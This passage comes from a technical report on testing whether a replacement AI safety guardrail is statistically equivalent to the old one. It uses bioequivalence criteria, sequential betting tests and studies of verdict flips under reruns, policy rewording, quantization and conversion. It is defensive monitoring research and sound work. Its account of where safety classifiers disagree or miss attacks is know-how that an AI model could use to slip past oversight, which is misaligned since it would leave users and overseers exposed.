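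$$\max\left\{\frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon_2^2},\ \frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^{4/3}}\right\} + k\cdot\max\{\tau,\ \tau^2\}, \qquad \text{where } \tau=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}$$

They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples, which is the same formula with the second term divided by log *k*. If ε₁ is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chan and colleagues' formula. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the second term dominates for large *k*, and the number of samples grows almost in proportion to *k*. Canonne and colleagues credit Valiant and Valiant with proving earlier that *k*/log *k* samples are necessary and sufficient in this case. Going from a thousand outcomes to a million then multiplies the number of samples by about 500, compared with 100 for distinguishing equal distributions from ones that are far apart.

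Tolerating small differences takes many samples because squared differences can rank pairs of distributions in the wrong order of distance. Suppose two guardrails differ by 5 points on each of two outcomes. Their L1 distance is 0.1, and their squared differences add up to 0.005. If another pair has an L1 distance of 0.2 spread evenly over a million outcomes, its squared differences add up to only 0.00000004, so by that measure the pair looks nearly identical. To find its L1 distance, a tester would need fairly good information about a million rare outcomes.

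Chan and colleagues prove that when squared differences are used as the distance itself, a test that allows a tolerance requires no more samples than a test of exact equality, up to a constant factor. The same is true of a test with a margin on the average squared per-prompt difference. However, this margin can't distinguish the two replacements on the borderline prompts, because their average squared differences are equal even though the average absolute difference is 10 points for one and 2 points for the other.

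The formula's two terms show how the number of samples needed for one prompt grows when ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₂ is 0.2. They leave out constant factors, so they cannot be used as sample sizes.

| Output | *k* | Equal or far | Added for tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 35 | 13 |
| "Safe" or one of 14 harm categories | 15 | 97 | 94 |
| Rationale with 20 two-way choices of wording | 1 million | 85,000 | 6 million |

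Log *k* is about 14 in the last row, so the true addition there could be as low as 450,000. Tolerance makes little difference for a verdict and is manageable for a list of categories. It is impractical for a rationale, because most rationales involve far more than 20 choices and the team would have to repeat the test for every prompt.

These are worst-case figures. If a guardrail nearly always gives one of five stock explanations, a team could compare those explanations with far fewer samples. But a guardrail that writes a long chain of thought will rarely write the same one twice. The team could sort the rationales into a few categories, such as the rule each one cites, and test whether the categories are equally common, or it could use a kernel that measures how similar two texts are. Either way, the result covers only the features that the categories or the kernel capture.

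### Three kinds of bioequivalence

Drug regulators once tried to require more than equal averages when comparing a generic drug with the original. In this comparison, patients correspond to prompts and doses to runs. The measurement is usually the logarithm of how much of the drug reaches the blood.

Average bioequivalence compares only the means of two drug products. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) keeps the usual rule that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the means must lie between 80% and 125%. Population bioequivalence also compares the total variances, which matters to a doctor choosing between the products for a new patient. Individual bioequivalence is meant for a patient who switches from one product to the other. Schall and Endrenyi write in *Bioequivalence* (2010) that Anderson and Hauck started the debate about switching by pointing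 out that products can be equivalent on average but not in each patient.

*Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes an extreme case in which the patients who respond most to one product respond least to the other. Responses to the two products could still have the same mean and variance. Guardrails B and C differ in this way, since they miss the same number of attacks but different ones.

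FDA's criterion for individual bioequivalence is

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2+\sigma_D^2+\sigma_{WT}^2-\sigma_{WR}^2}{\sigma_{WR}^2} \le \theta_I$$

*T* is the new product and *R* is the original (reference) product. The μ terms are the overall means, and σ_D² measures how much the difference between the products varies from patient to patient. The last two terms of the numerator are the variances between doses of the same product in the same patient. If the reference varies little, the denominator is a constant, 0.04. The 95% upper confidence bound must not exceed the limit θ_I, which is 2.49. FDA recommends giving every patient each product twice, in alternation, to estimate the variances.

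FDA derives the criterion by comparing the squared difference between a dose of the new product and a dose of the reference in the same patient with the squared difference between two doses of the reference. For verdicts, the numerator is therefore the discordance minus the old guardrail's self-disagreement. This is the same comparison that failed to distinguish B from a copy of A.

With A as the reference, the means are equal. The per-prompt differences have a variance of 0.09, B's verdicts never vary on a given prompt, and A's have a variance of 0.09. The numerator is 0 + 0.09 + 0 − 0.09, or zero, the same as for two identical guardrails. So B passes under any positive limit, given enough data. The other comparisons give these values:

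| Old guardrail | New guardrail | Difference in means | Population criterion | Individual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The individual criterion rejects C as a replacement for B, although the other two criteria would accept it. It also rejects A as a replacement for B, but accepts B as a replacement for A. The limit of 2.49 comes from drug measurements and would be far too loose for verdicts, since it would allow a discordance of about 40% with A as the reference.

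Drug companies objected to letting a reduction in variance make up for a real difference. *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000), from the American drug industry's trade association, warned that this trade-off might do the public more harm than good. The association also found no clinical evidence that justified the extra burden on companies.

FDA's guidance limits the trade-off by also requiring the estimated ratio of the means to be between 80% and 125%, so lower variability can't make up for a large difference in means. This requirement doesn't help with A and B, whose means are equal.

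A steadier guardrail isn't necessarily better. B is steady, for example, but it always lets the same 100 attacks through. A steadier drug may well be better for patients, so supporters of the criterion could reply that it should reward steadiness in drugs. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) counts the comparison of variances within patients among the advantages of individual bioequivalence, along with the ability to detect differences that vary from patient to patient.

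A better solution is to test the components separately. Liu and colleagues report that China and the United States use a separate test to compare within-patient variability for certain drugs whose effective and toxic doses are close. For guardrails, dropping the two within-prompt variances from the numerator leaves (μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D², which is the average squared per-prompt difference. For A and B, it is 0.09 whichever is the reference.

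FDA's 2001 guidance kept average bioequivalence as the standard and allowed individual bioequivalence in some circumstances. FDA left individual bioequivalence out of another guidance in 2003, and by 2022 described it as not currently used in regulation. Population bioequivalence remained in use, mainly for certain laboratory tests. In May 2026, FDA replaced the 2001 guidance with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*. The announcement mentions population but not individual bioequivalence.

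Schall and Endrenyi think this experience vindicated average bioequivalence. They cite literature reviews that found no published clinical failure of a product that had met the average standard. One critic had called individual bioequivalence a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem. FDA has since lowered the equivalence rating of at least one generic that met the standard, Accord Healthcare's version of the immunosuppressant tacrolimus, after studies suggested it could produce higher peak concentrations than the original.

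Comparing averages may not be enough for guardrails, even if it is usually enough for drugs, because attackers look for the prompts that a new guardrail misses. A patient's unusual response to a generic drug affects only that patient, and nobody seeks such patients out.

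## Testing while the data arrive

The tests so far assume a fixed number of prompts and a single analysis. They are not valid if a team comparing two guardrails on live traffic checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look conclusive, because each extra look raises the probability that the result will cross the cutoff by chance.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows how fast the false alarms build up when two treatments are identical and researchers test at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

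| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Repeating an ordinary test for a difference as data arrive, without ever stopping, is certain to eventually find a difference that doesn't exist. Repeating an equivalence test also raises the chance of error, but the errors are false findings of equivalence.

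The simplest remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. With ten looks, a level of 1.06% at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, if the team fixes the number of looks in advance. Pocock applies the method to a lymphoma trial with five looks, where a significant result at any look required a p-value below 0.0158. The last look gave a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05, so the result was inconclusive.

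Planning a few analyses during data collection adds little to the required sample size. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a kidney treatment trial, specified three analyses and 560 patients, instead of the 546 needed for a single analysis. The increase was small because the significance level was very strict at the first analysis (0.15%) and close to the usual 5% at the last (4.37%). But a team whose software checks after every prompt needs a test that stays valid for any number of checks.

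### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test dates from the 1940s, when factories used it for quality control. Suppose the old guardrail is known to block 90% of attacks, and the team wants to know whether the new one blocks only 85%. The rates between these two form an indifference region, where either answer is acceptable to the team.

After each attack, the team divides the probability of the results so far if the block rate is 85% by their probability if it is 90%. Each allowed attack multiplies this ratio by 1.5 (0.15/0.10), and each blocked attack multiplies it by 0.944 (0.85/0.90). The team concludes that the block rate has dropped if the ratio reaches 16, and that it hasn't if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits are 0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a drop to 85%.

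Wald's test takes about 130 attacks on average if the true rate is 90% and about 170 if it is 85%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 250. Wald's test is slowest inside the indifference region, where it takes about 200 on average. It reaches a decision there with probability 1, contrary to a warning in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, but a single run has no maximum length.

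### Betting against the null hypothesis

If the true block rate is 90%, the next attack leaves Wald's ratio unchanged on average, because 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Testing by betting extends this idea to many other null hypotheses.

In the earlier comparison, the old guardrail alone blocked 35 prompts and the new one alone blocked 15. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each disagreement, bets a fifth of their current wealth that the old guardrail is the one that blocks. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the block rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the wealth can't grow on average. After these 50 disagreements, it is 1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or about 20.8.

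A gambler who starts a fair game with a wealth of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The team can therefore check after every prompt and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call this wealth process an e-process. The gambler may change the stake at any time, as long as they set it before seeing the next result and never risk more than they have.

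This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.005 for the same counts, while a wealth of 20.8 is barely enough to reject at the 5% level. With 34 disagreements one way and 16 the other, the wealth would be 13.9 and the team would have to continue testing.

### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to check whether a model's behavior has changed by more than a tolerance, ε. The test works as follows:

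1. Send the next prompt to the original model and the current one, and score both outputs for some behavior, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. Call the scores *b* and *b*′.
2. Feed each score to a small neural network, φ, trained on earlier batches to give higher values to scores typical of the original model. Its outputs must stay between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

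4. Stop and report a change if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% significance level. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the data so far and continue.

The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the wealth can't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies.

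Richter and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers and saved ten corrupted versions during training. Every version continued texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that can provoke toxic output, and an automated service scored the toxicity. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the versions of Llama closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When both sets of outputs came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

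Each of those false alarm rates comes from only 24 runs, so a single false alarm adds 4.2 percentage points. The mathematical guarantee is much better evidence than the experiment. A comparison with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch of 25 has the same limitation. The repeated test gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third, while the betting test gave one in total. Pocock's table is more convincing evidence against repeated testing.

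The experiments with a tolerance used versions of Llama fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. Tolerances ranged from 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama and itself with different sampling settings, to 0.076, Llama's distance from a version tuned to refuse less. At the lowest tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run, and it detected them less often as the tolerance rose. These tolerances are hard to interpret because, for some pairs, the estimated distance kept rising as the network received more training data, so 0.0038 partly reflects how much data the network had.

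Dividing by e^ε also makes the test weaker than it needs to be. Suppose the scores are verdicts and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The old guardrail alone blocks 6% of prompts and the new one alone blocks another 2%, so the true difference in block rates is 4 points. Wealth grows in the long run only if the average logarithm of the multiplier is positive. The best bet adds 0.0105 to this average, but the division subtracts 0.02, so the wealth shrinks even though the difference is twice the tolerance. This example contradicts the claim in an appendix to the paper that a winning bet exists whenever the distance exceeds the tolerance.

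*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by including the tolerance in the bet. Let *x* be 1 if only the old guardrail blocks a prompt, −1 if only the new one does, and 0 if they agree. In its simplest form, the multiplier is 1 + λ(x − 0.02), where λ is the stake. A smaller stake now also reduces the amount subtracted for the tolerance, so whenever the true difference exceeds 2 percentage points, some stake makes the wealth grow over time. In the example, a stake of 0.25 would reach a wealth of 20 after about 1,100 prompts on average.

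Neither bet would distinguish the earlier guardrails A and B, because their block rates are equal. The team could instead run each guardrail twice per prompt and bet on the product from the two-run estimator. If the team staked half its wealth each time, it would need about 90 prompts to reach a rejection for A and B.

The detection rates come from small models released in 2024 or earlier and may not apply to current ones, though the bound on false alarms doesn't depend on the model.

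### From detecting a change to showing equivalence

The test of Richter and colleagues can show that a change is larger than the tolerance, but it cannot show equivalence, because its null hypothesis is that the models are within the tolerance. If the wealth stays below 20, the models may be close, or the gambler may have bet badly or seen too few prompts.

To show equivalence, the gamblers have to bet that the difference is small. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) gives a sequential version of TOST, with one gambler betting against each of its two null hypotheses. The team declares equivalence when both gamblers have a wealth of at least 20. If the guardrails are not equivalent, one of the gamblers can't expect to make a profit, so the chance of falsely declaring equivalence is at most 5%.

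With a 2-point margin and a stake of 0.25, the gambler who bets against a drop of 2 points or more has a multiplier of 1 + 0.25(0.02 − x). It is 1.005 when the guardrails agree, 0.755 when only the old one blocks and 1.255 when only the new one does. For the other gambler, the last two values are swapped. Each agreement therefore increases both gamblers' money by 0.5%.

A team can also run such a pair of gamblers against every possible value of the difference and keep the values against which neither gambler has yet reached 20. This produces a confidence sequence, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines as a series of sets that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Here that probability is at least 90%, because each gambler has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding the true value. The team declares equivalence once all the remaining values lie inside the margin.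 *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) constructs confidence sequences for two separate streams of yes-or-no results, which would suit a team that sends half its traffic to each guardrail.

With a discordance of 8%, a 2-point margin and no true difference, a fixed-sample test needs 1,713 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Under the same conditions, half of sequential tests with two gamblers who stake 0.25 finish within about 1,600 prompts, but it takes about 2,500 for 80% of them to finish. The team therefore has to plan for nearly 50% more prompts to have the same chance of success.

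The sequential test is more robust to a wrong guess about the true difference. If that difference is 1 point, the fixed test of 1,713 prompts will probably fail, and adding prompts afterwards would count as another look. The sequential test can continue, but its progress depends on the stake. At a stake of 0.25, one of the gamblers would make no progress, while at 0.125 that gambler would need about 4,900 prompts on average. A team that can't guess the difference can divide the initial wealth among several stakes, which slows the test slightly but avoids relying on a single badly chosen stake.

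### Saving labels

Stopping early saves little money if each prompt costs a fraction of a cent, but it can save a lot if people have to label the prompts as harmful or harmless. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) adds a shortcut to the earlier idea of labeling only the disagreements. The difference between two classifiers' error rates can't exceed the discordance, so once a confidence sequence shows the discordance is below the margin, the team can accept the new classifier without labeling anything. In tests on 785 pairs of old and new classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed with no labels. Those that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when every sampled input was labeled.

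The shortcut could fail even an unchanged guardrail at a 2-point margin, because two runs of the same reasoning guardrail disagree on about 2.5% of prompts. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, it could also pass a replacement that misses every attack the old guardrail caught, since those misses would add at most 1% to the discordance. To rule this out, the team would have to identify the harmful prompts and apply the bound to them alone.

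Zhou, Xie and Liu's method, SOLD, uses a language model as a judge to decide which disagreements people should label. In eight comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, random labeling without the judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD on average. A standard rule that rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident needed 9.5 times as many. Under that rule, a single confident mistake by the judge could ruin the gambler, so every stake has to be small.

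### After the replacement

Once the new guardrail is running, the team no longer knows when a change might occur. A gambler who bets on a change every day from launch could lose nearly everything before one happens, and would then take a long time to recover. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every observation and adding up the wealth of all the gamblers.

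A monitor that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm, so the guarantee also changes, to a minimum average wait before a false alarm. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 30,000, that wait is at least 30,000 observations, or 30 days for a team that checks 1,000 verdicts a day. The method compares new observations with a stored sample from before any change, so the team doesn't have to keep the old guardrail running. Using a stored sample makes the guarantee approximate, although a sample of 30 was enough in the experiments.

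A monitor on live traffic also reacts to changes in what users send. To isolate changes in the guardrail, the team can draw test prompts at random from a fixed list, perhaps of borderline inputs like those used in some audits of live services. Changing traffic can also make confidence sequences miss their target more often than intended. In Balachandran's simulations with sudden bursts of change, a sequence designed to miss at most 5% of the time missed a moving average in 16% of streams. Restarting it on recent data reduced this to 6.5%.

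Before a replacement, a fixed equivalence test is usually the better choice. The team already has its prompts and can run them all at once, so it gains little from stopping early, and a sequential test would need a larger budget. A sequential test makes sense when labels are expensive or the likely difference is hard to guess. After the replacement, a sequential alarm fits better because traffic keeps arriving and a provider may change the model without notice. But months without an alarm don't show that the guardrail is still equivalent to the old one. A team that needs to know this has to run another equivalence test.

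## Experiments that repeat verdicts or alter the model on purpose

Many of the calculations so far assumed convenient figures, such as a discordance of 8%. Researchers can measure the real figures by rerunning a system unchanged, or by making one known change and rerunning it. Because they control what changes, they can also tell what caused any extra disagreement.

### Rerunning an unchanged system

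Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open chat models, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests received more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

These figures are higher than the self-disagreement rates, which compare only two runs. If four replies refuse and one complies, Larsen counts a flip, but only four of the ten possible pairs of replies disagree. Larsen also reports that 97.7% of replies at temperature zero and 94.2% at temperature 1 had the most common label for their request. Together, the figures imply that two runs disagree on about 4% of requests at temperature zero and 10% at temperature 1.

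Some of this disagreement comes from the labeling. One of the chat models, Qwen 2.5, gave five byte-identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, yet Claude labeled 9 of those sets inconsistently. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the rest, its labeling would account for about 51 of the 81 requests that flipped for Qwen 2.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such sets. A guardrail outputs a verdict directly, so its output doesn't need separate labeling, and a chat model's refusals are a poor guide to how often a guardrail's verdict changes on the same input.

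Some studies have run dedicated guardrails repeatedly, but they often report only how much overall accuracy varied. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems and ran most of those tested on content moderation five times. They call the variation between runs negligible because the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 points. That is small for an overall score, but changes in verdicts on individual prompts can cancel out in that score.

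A rough self-disagreement rate can still be worked out from the standard deviation (SD). If chance affects each prompt independently, the variance of the accuracy over *N* prompts is the average of p(1 − p), divided by *N*, where *p* is a prompt's verdict probability. Self-disagreement is the average of 2p(1 − p), so

$$\text{self-disagreement} \approx 2N \times \text{SD}^2$$

The first four rows below use the detection rates that Waibl and colleagues reported on harmful prompts, at or near temperature zero. The last two use accuracies from *LPG* (2026), which ran several guardrails 15 times at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.

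| Guardrail | Prompts | SD between runs (points) | Estimated self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1,100 | Under 0.05 | Under 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1,100 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1,100 | 0.48 | 5% |
| XGuard | 1,100 | 0.72 | 12% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 100 | 1.02 | 2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 100 | 2.27 | 10% |

The estimates from five runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and those from *LPG* may be too high because they mix three temperatures. Even so, the guardrails differ greatly. Some that answer in a few words almost never change their verdicts, while gpt-oss-safeguard and GuardReasoner, which reason before answering, may change theirs on one prompt in 10 or 20. The only direct measurement here for a reasoning guardrail is the 2.5% reported earlier.

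Language models used as judges also give less consistent verdicts at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which two runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Even difficult cases can be stable at a low temperature. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 1,000 content moderation decisions on each of 100 contested cases at temperature 0.1, and each case got the same decision every time. The reasoning was unstable in half of the cases, so comparing the written rationales would have revealed variation that didn't affect the verdicts.

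### Rewording the policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning would change LLM judges' verdicts, and used reruns as a baseline. The judges read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe", much as a guardrail does.

They first ran each judge three times on identical input at temperature zero and measured its self-disagreement as the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts. They then ran the judge with each reworded policy and subtracted this baseline from the share of verdicts that changed. The rewrites altered the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions into a separate section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning.

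Weng and colleagues also checked whether the policy affected the judges' verdicts at all. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The last column below gives the share that changed, without subtracting the baseline.

| Judge | Reruns that disagree | Extra flips, all rewordings (points) | Extra flips, exceptions moved (points) | Flips, strict to lenient |
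|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |

Most of GPT-5.4 mini's verdict changes would probably have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Without the baseline, it would look almost twice as sensitive to wording as Claude Haiku 4.5, because 7.9% of its verdicts changed, compared with 4.3% for Haiku. The largest effect of any single rewrite was 10.4 points, for Gemini with altered sentence structure, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 9.1.

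This baseline has a flaw, however. Weng and colleagues reran only the original policy and used each reworded one once. If s_A is the self-disagreement with the original policy and s_B is the self-disagreement with the reworded one, the formula for discordance gives

$$\text{extra flips} = D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_B - s_A)$$

A rewording that makes the judge more consistent therefore hides some of the real change, just as guardrail B passed when compared with the more erratic A. GPT-5.6 Sol's result of −0.8 could be chance, or it could combine a real effect of wording with a drop in self-disagreement. Running each reworded policy three times as well would show which. Weng and colleagues also doubled the reruns of the original policy, which doesn't answer this question, but it showed that three reruns were enough to estimate the baseline within about 0.4 points.

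The rates also depend on the cases. Half of the cases sampled from the main benchmark were ones that people label differently under strict and lenient standards, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. But even when the analysis was restricted to clear cases, rewording caused 2.7 to 6.5 points of extra flips in the four smaller judges.

In 153 comparisons, Gemini's answer to the reworded policy contained no readable verdict, and counting all of these as flips would raise its extra flips from 7.6 to 26.6 points. In identical runs by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a general model used as a guardrail, gave no verdict on 260 to 299 of 1,400 prompts. Leaving such prompts out could hide a large difference, so a team has to decide before the comparison whether its software will treat a missing verdict as a block or an allow.

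A judge that gives stable verdicts when rerun may still change them under other conditions. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on difficult moderation tasks. On average, the models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers reran the same input, added a meaningless string or swapped the order of two arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest at 2%, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure to reconsider.

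### Compressing the model

A company may compress a guardrail through quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied how quantization affects reward models, which give numerical scores to a chatbot's answers. They compared 16-bit reward models with 4-bit copies on 2,985 pairs of answers and counted a flip whenever a copy and its original preferred different answers.

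In one 1-billion-parameter model, 119 decisions (4%) flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The 90% interval for the change, about −0.6 to 0.6 points, would pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. Across the six main models and four compression methods, the flip rate ranged from 1.1% to 12.3% and was generally lower for larger models.

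*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar finding for language models in general, in which compression changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse while accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trained a reasoning guardrail and a label-only one on the same data and found that reasoning didn't improve accuracy, but the two may likewise have given different verdicts on many prompts.

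To explain where the flips occur, Shewale and colleagues use a simple noise model. The margin *m* is the difference between the scores of the two answers (not to be confused with the equivalence margin, M). Compression adds an error to *m*, and the decision flips if the error is large enough to change its sign. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

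$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The flip probability is 50% for a tie, 16% for a margin of one σ, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. Shewale and colleagues measured σ from the changes in the margins, without using the flips. In each of the 30 settings they tested, 88.9% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. Few decisions started with margins that small. For one compression method, 25% did in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7% in one with 8 billion, which helps explain why the larger model flipped less often.

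The model predicts where flips will occur better than it predicts how many there will be. It overestimated the number in all 30 settings, typically by 20% to 45%. Measuring the flip rate on some of the data gave a better estimate for the rest, and a team that has both versions of a guardrail can do the same.

None of these compression experiments used a guardrail, but the noise model is easy to adapt. For a guardrail that answers in one word, with logits *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe" and a threshold *t*, the margin is

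$$m = (u-s) - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The question about picking a shed lock has a logit gap of 0.4, so its margin at a threshold of 0.5 is also 0.4. If compression typically changes the gap by 0.4, the verdict has a 16% chance of flipping. The 16% is the expected share of prompts with that margin whose verdicts compression would flip, not how often the verdict would change between separate runs on one prompt.

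There is good reason to doubt that the flip rates would carry over to guardrails. An error that raises every score equally cancels out when a reward model compares two answers, but a guardrail compares one score with a fixed threshold. If compression lowered every logit gap by 0.5, every prompt with a margin between 0 and 0.5 would change from block to allow, and none would change from allow to block. This would violate the assumption that errors average zero.

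Shewale and colleagues also tested three language models as judges. As in a guardrail, a judge's margin is the difference between two verdict logits. The noise model predicted too few flips in two of six settings. For one compressed 3-billion-parameter judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of 3σ to 5σ. The noise model fits a guardrail that reasons first even less well, because compression can change the chain of thought and turn a confident block into a confident allow. So a team can expect many flips near the threshold, but prompts that score far from it can flip too.

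Scores can give another rough estimate of the number of flips. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation distance. If this held for one-word guardrails, an average change of 3 percentage points in the probability of "unsafe" would change about 3% of greedy verdicts. But the ratio is an average for ordinary text and could be far off for a guardrail with unusually many or few scores near its threshold.

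Comparing a model with its compressed copy also requires rerunning both. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counted how many decisions changed when identical builds of two decision models were restarted. For one model, restarting changed no decisions at 16 bits, 5 at 8 bits and 20 at 4 bits, while compression to 4 bits changed 139. Rerunning only the 16-bit original would have shown no noise.

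### Converting the model for another platform

Software called a converter often has to translate a model into another format before the model can run on a phone or a particular server. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a small text classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Rane then compared every decision with the original model's, using 7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier.

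All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision, but many of the conversions to 8-bit integers did not. On two image classifiers, ResNet 50 and DeiT, four 8-bit conversions kept accuracy within 1 point of the original but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. On the other two, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, every 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy, by up to 84 points.

Rane had predicted that small margins would identify the flipped inputs for every 8-bit image conversion. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 90% to 97% on ResNet 50 and DeiT but only 68% on MobileNetV3 and 63% on EfficientNet, so the prediction failed. A conversion that changes most decisions has to change confident ones too. The margin still worked for a ResNet 50 conversion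 that lost 1.9 points of accuracy, which is outside the 1-point limit.

Of the five, the text classifier is the most similar to a small guardrail. Three common 8-bit conversions changed 0.3% to 1.8% of its decisions, nearly all of which had small margins, but another 8-bit conversion changed 47% and made the classifier useless. Format alone therefore does not reliably predict how a converted guardrail will behave.

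Some converters also need a few hundred sample inputs to decide how to round. Rane built the same 8-bit version of ResNet 50 twice with different samples, and the two builds disagreed on 3.4% of images. One of them disagreed with the original model on 4.1%. So testing one build can't certify the next, even if the team follows the same procedure.

Rane also proposes a check that takes little compute. It uses the 200 inputs with the smallest margins in the original model, chosen from a pool of 2,000 before any conversion, and flags a conversion if any of the 200 decisions changes. The check caught all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test and flagged none of the 35 exact conversions. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet 50 changed 51 of these 200 decisions, compared with 10 of 200 chosen at random.

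This rule works because Rane's original models are perfectly repeatable. For a guardrail that varies between runs, the rule would have the same problem as a file of stored answers. The team could keep the 200 prompts, run both versions several times on each, and use the permutation test within each prompt.

### Which changes matter most

The studies used different tasks and inputs, so the rates below give only a rough ranking.

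| Change | System | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion with strict 32-bit arithmetic | Image and text classifiers | 0% |
| 8-bit conversion that keeps accuracy | Image and text classifiers | 0.3% to 4.1% |
| Rerun at temperature zero | Safety judges | 0.7% to 6.8% |
| Policy reworded, including rerun noise | Safety judges | 4.3% to 8.7% |
| 4-bit compression | Reward models | 1.1% to 12.3% |
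| Replacement with a different guardrail | Leading systems in *BELLS-O*, harmful prompts | 2.8% to 9.5% |
| Strict policy made lenient | Safety judges | 32% to 71% |

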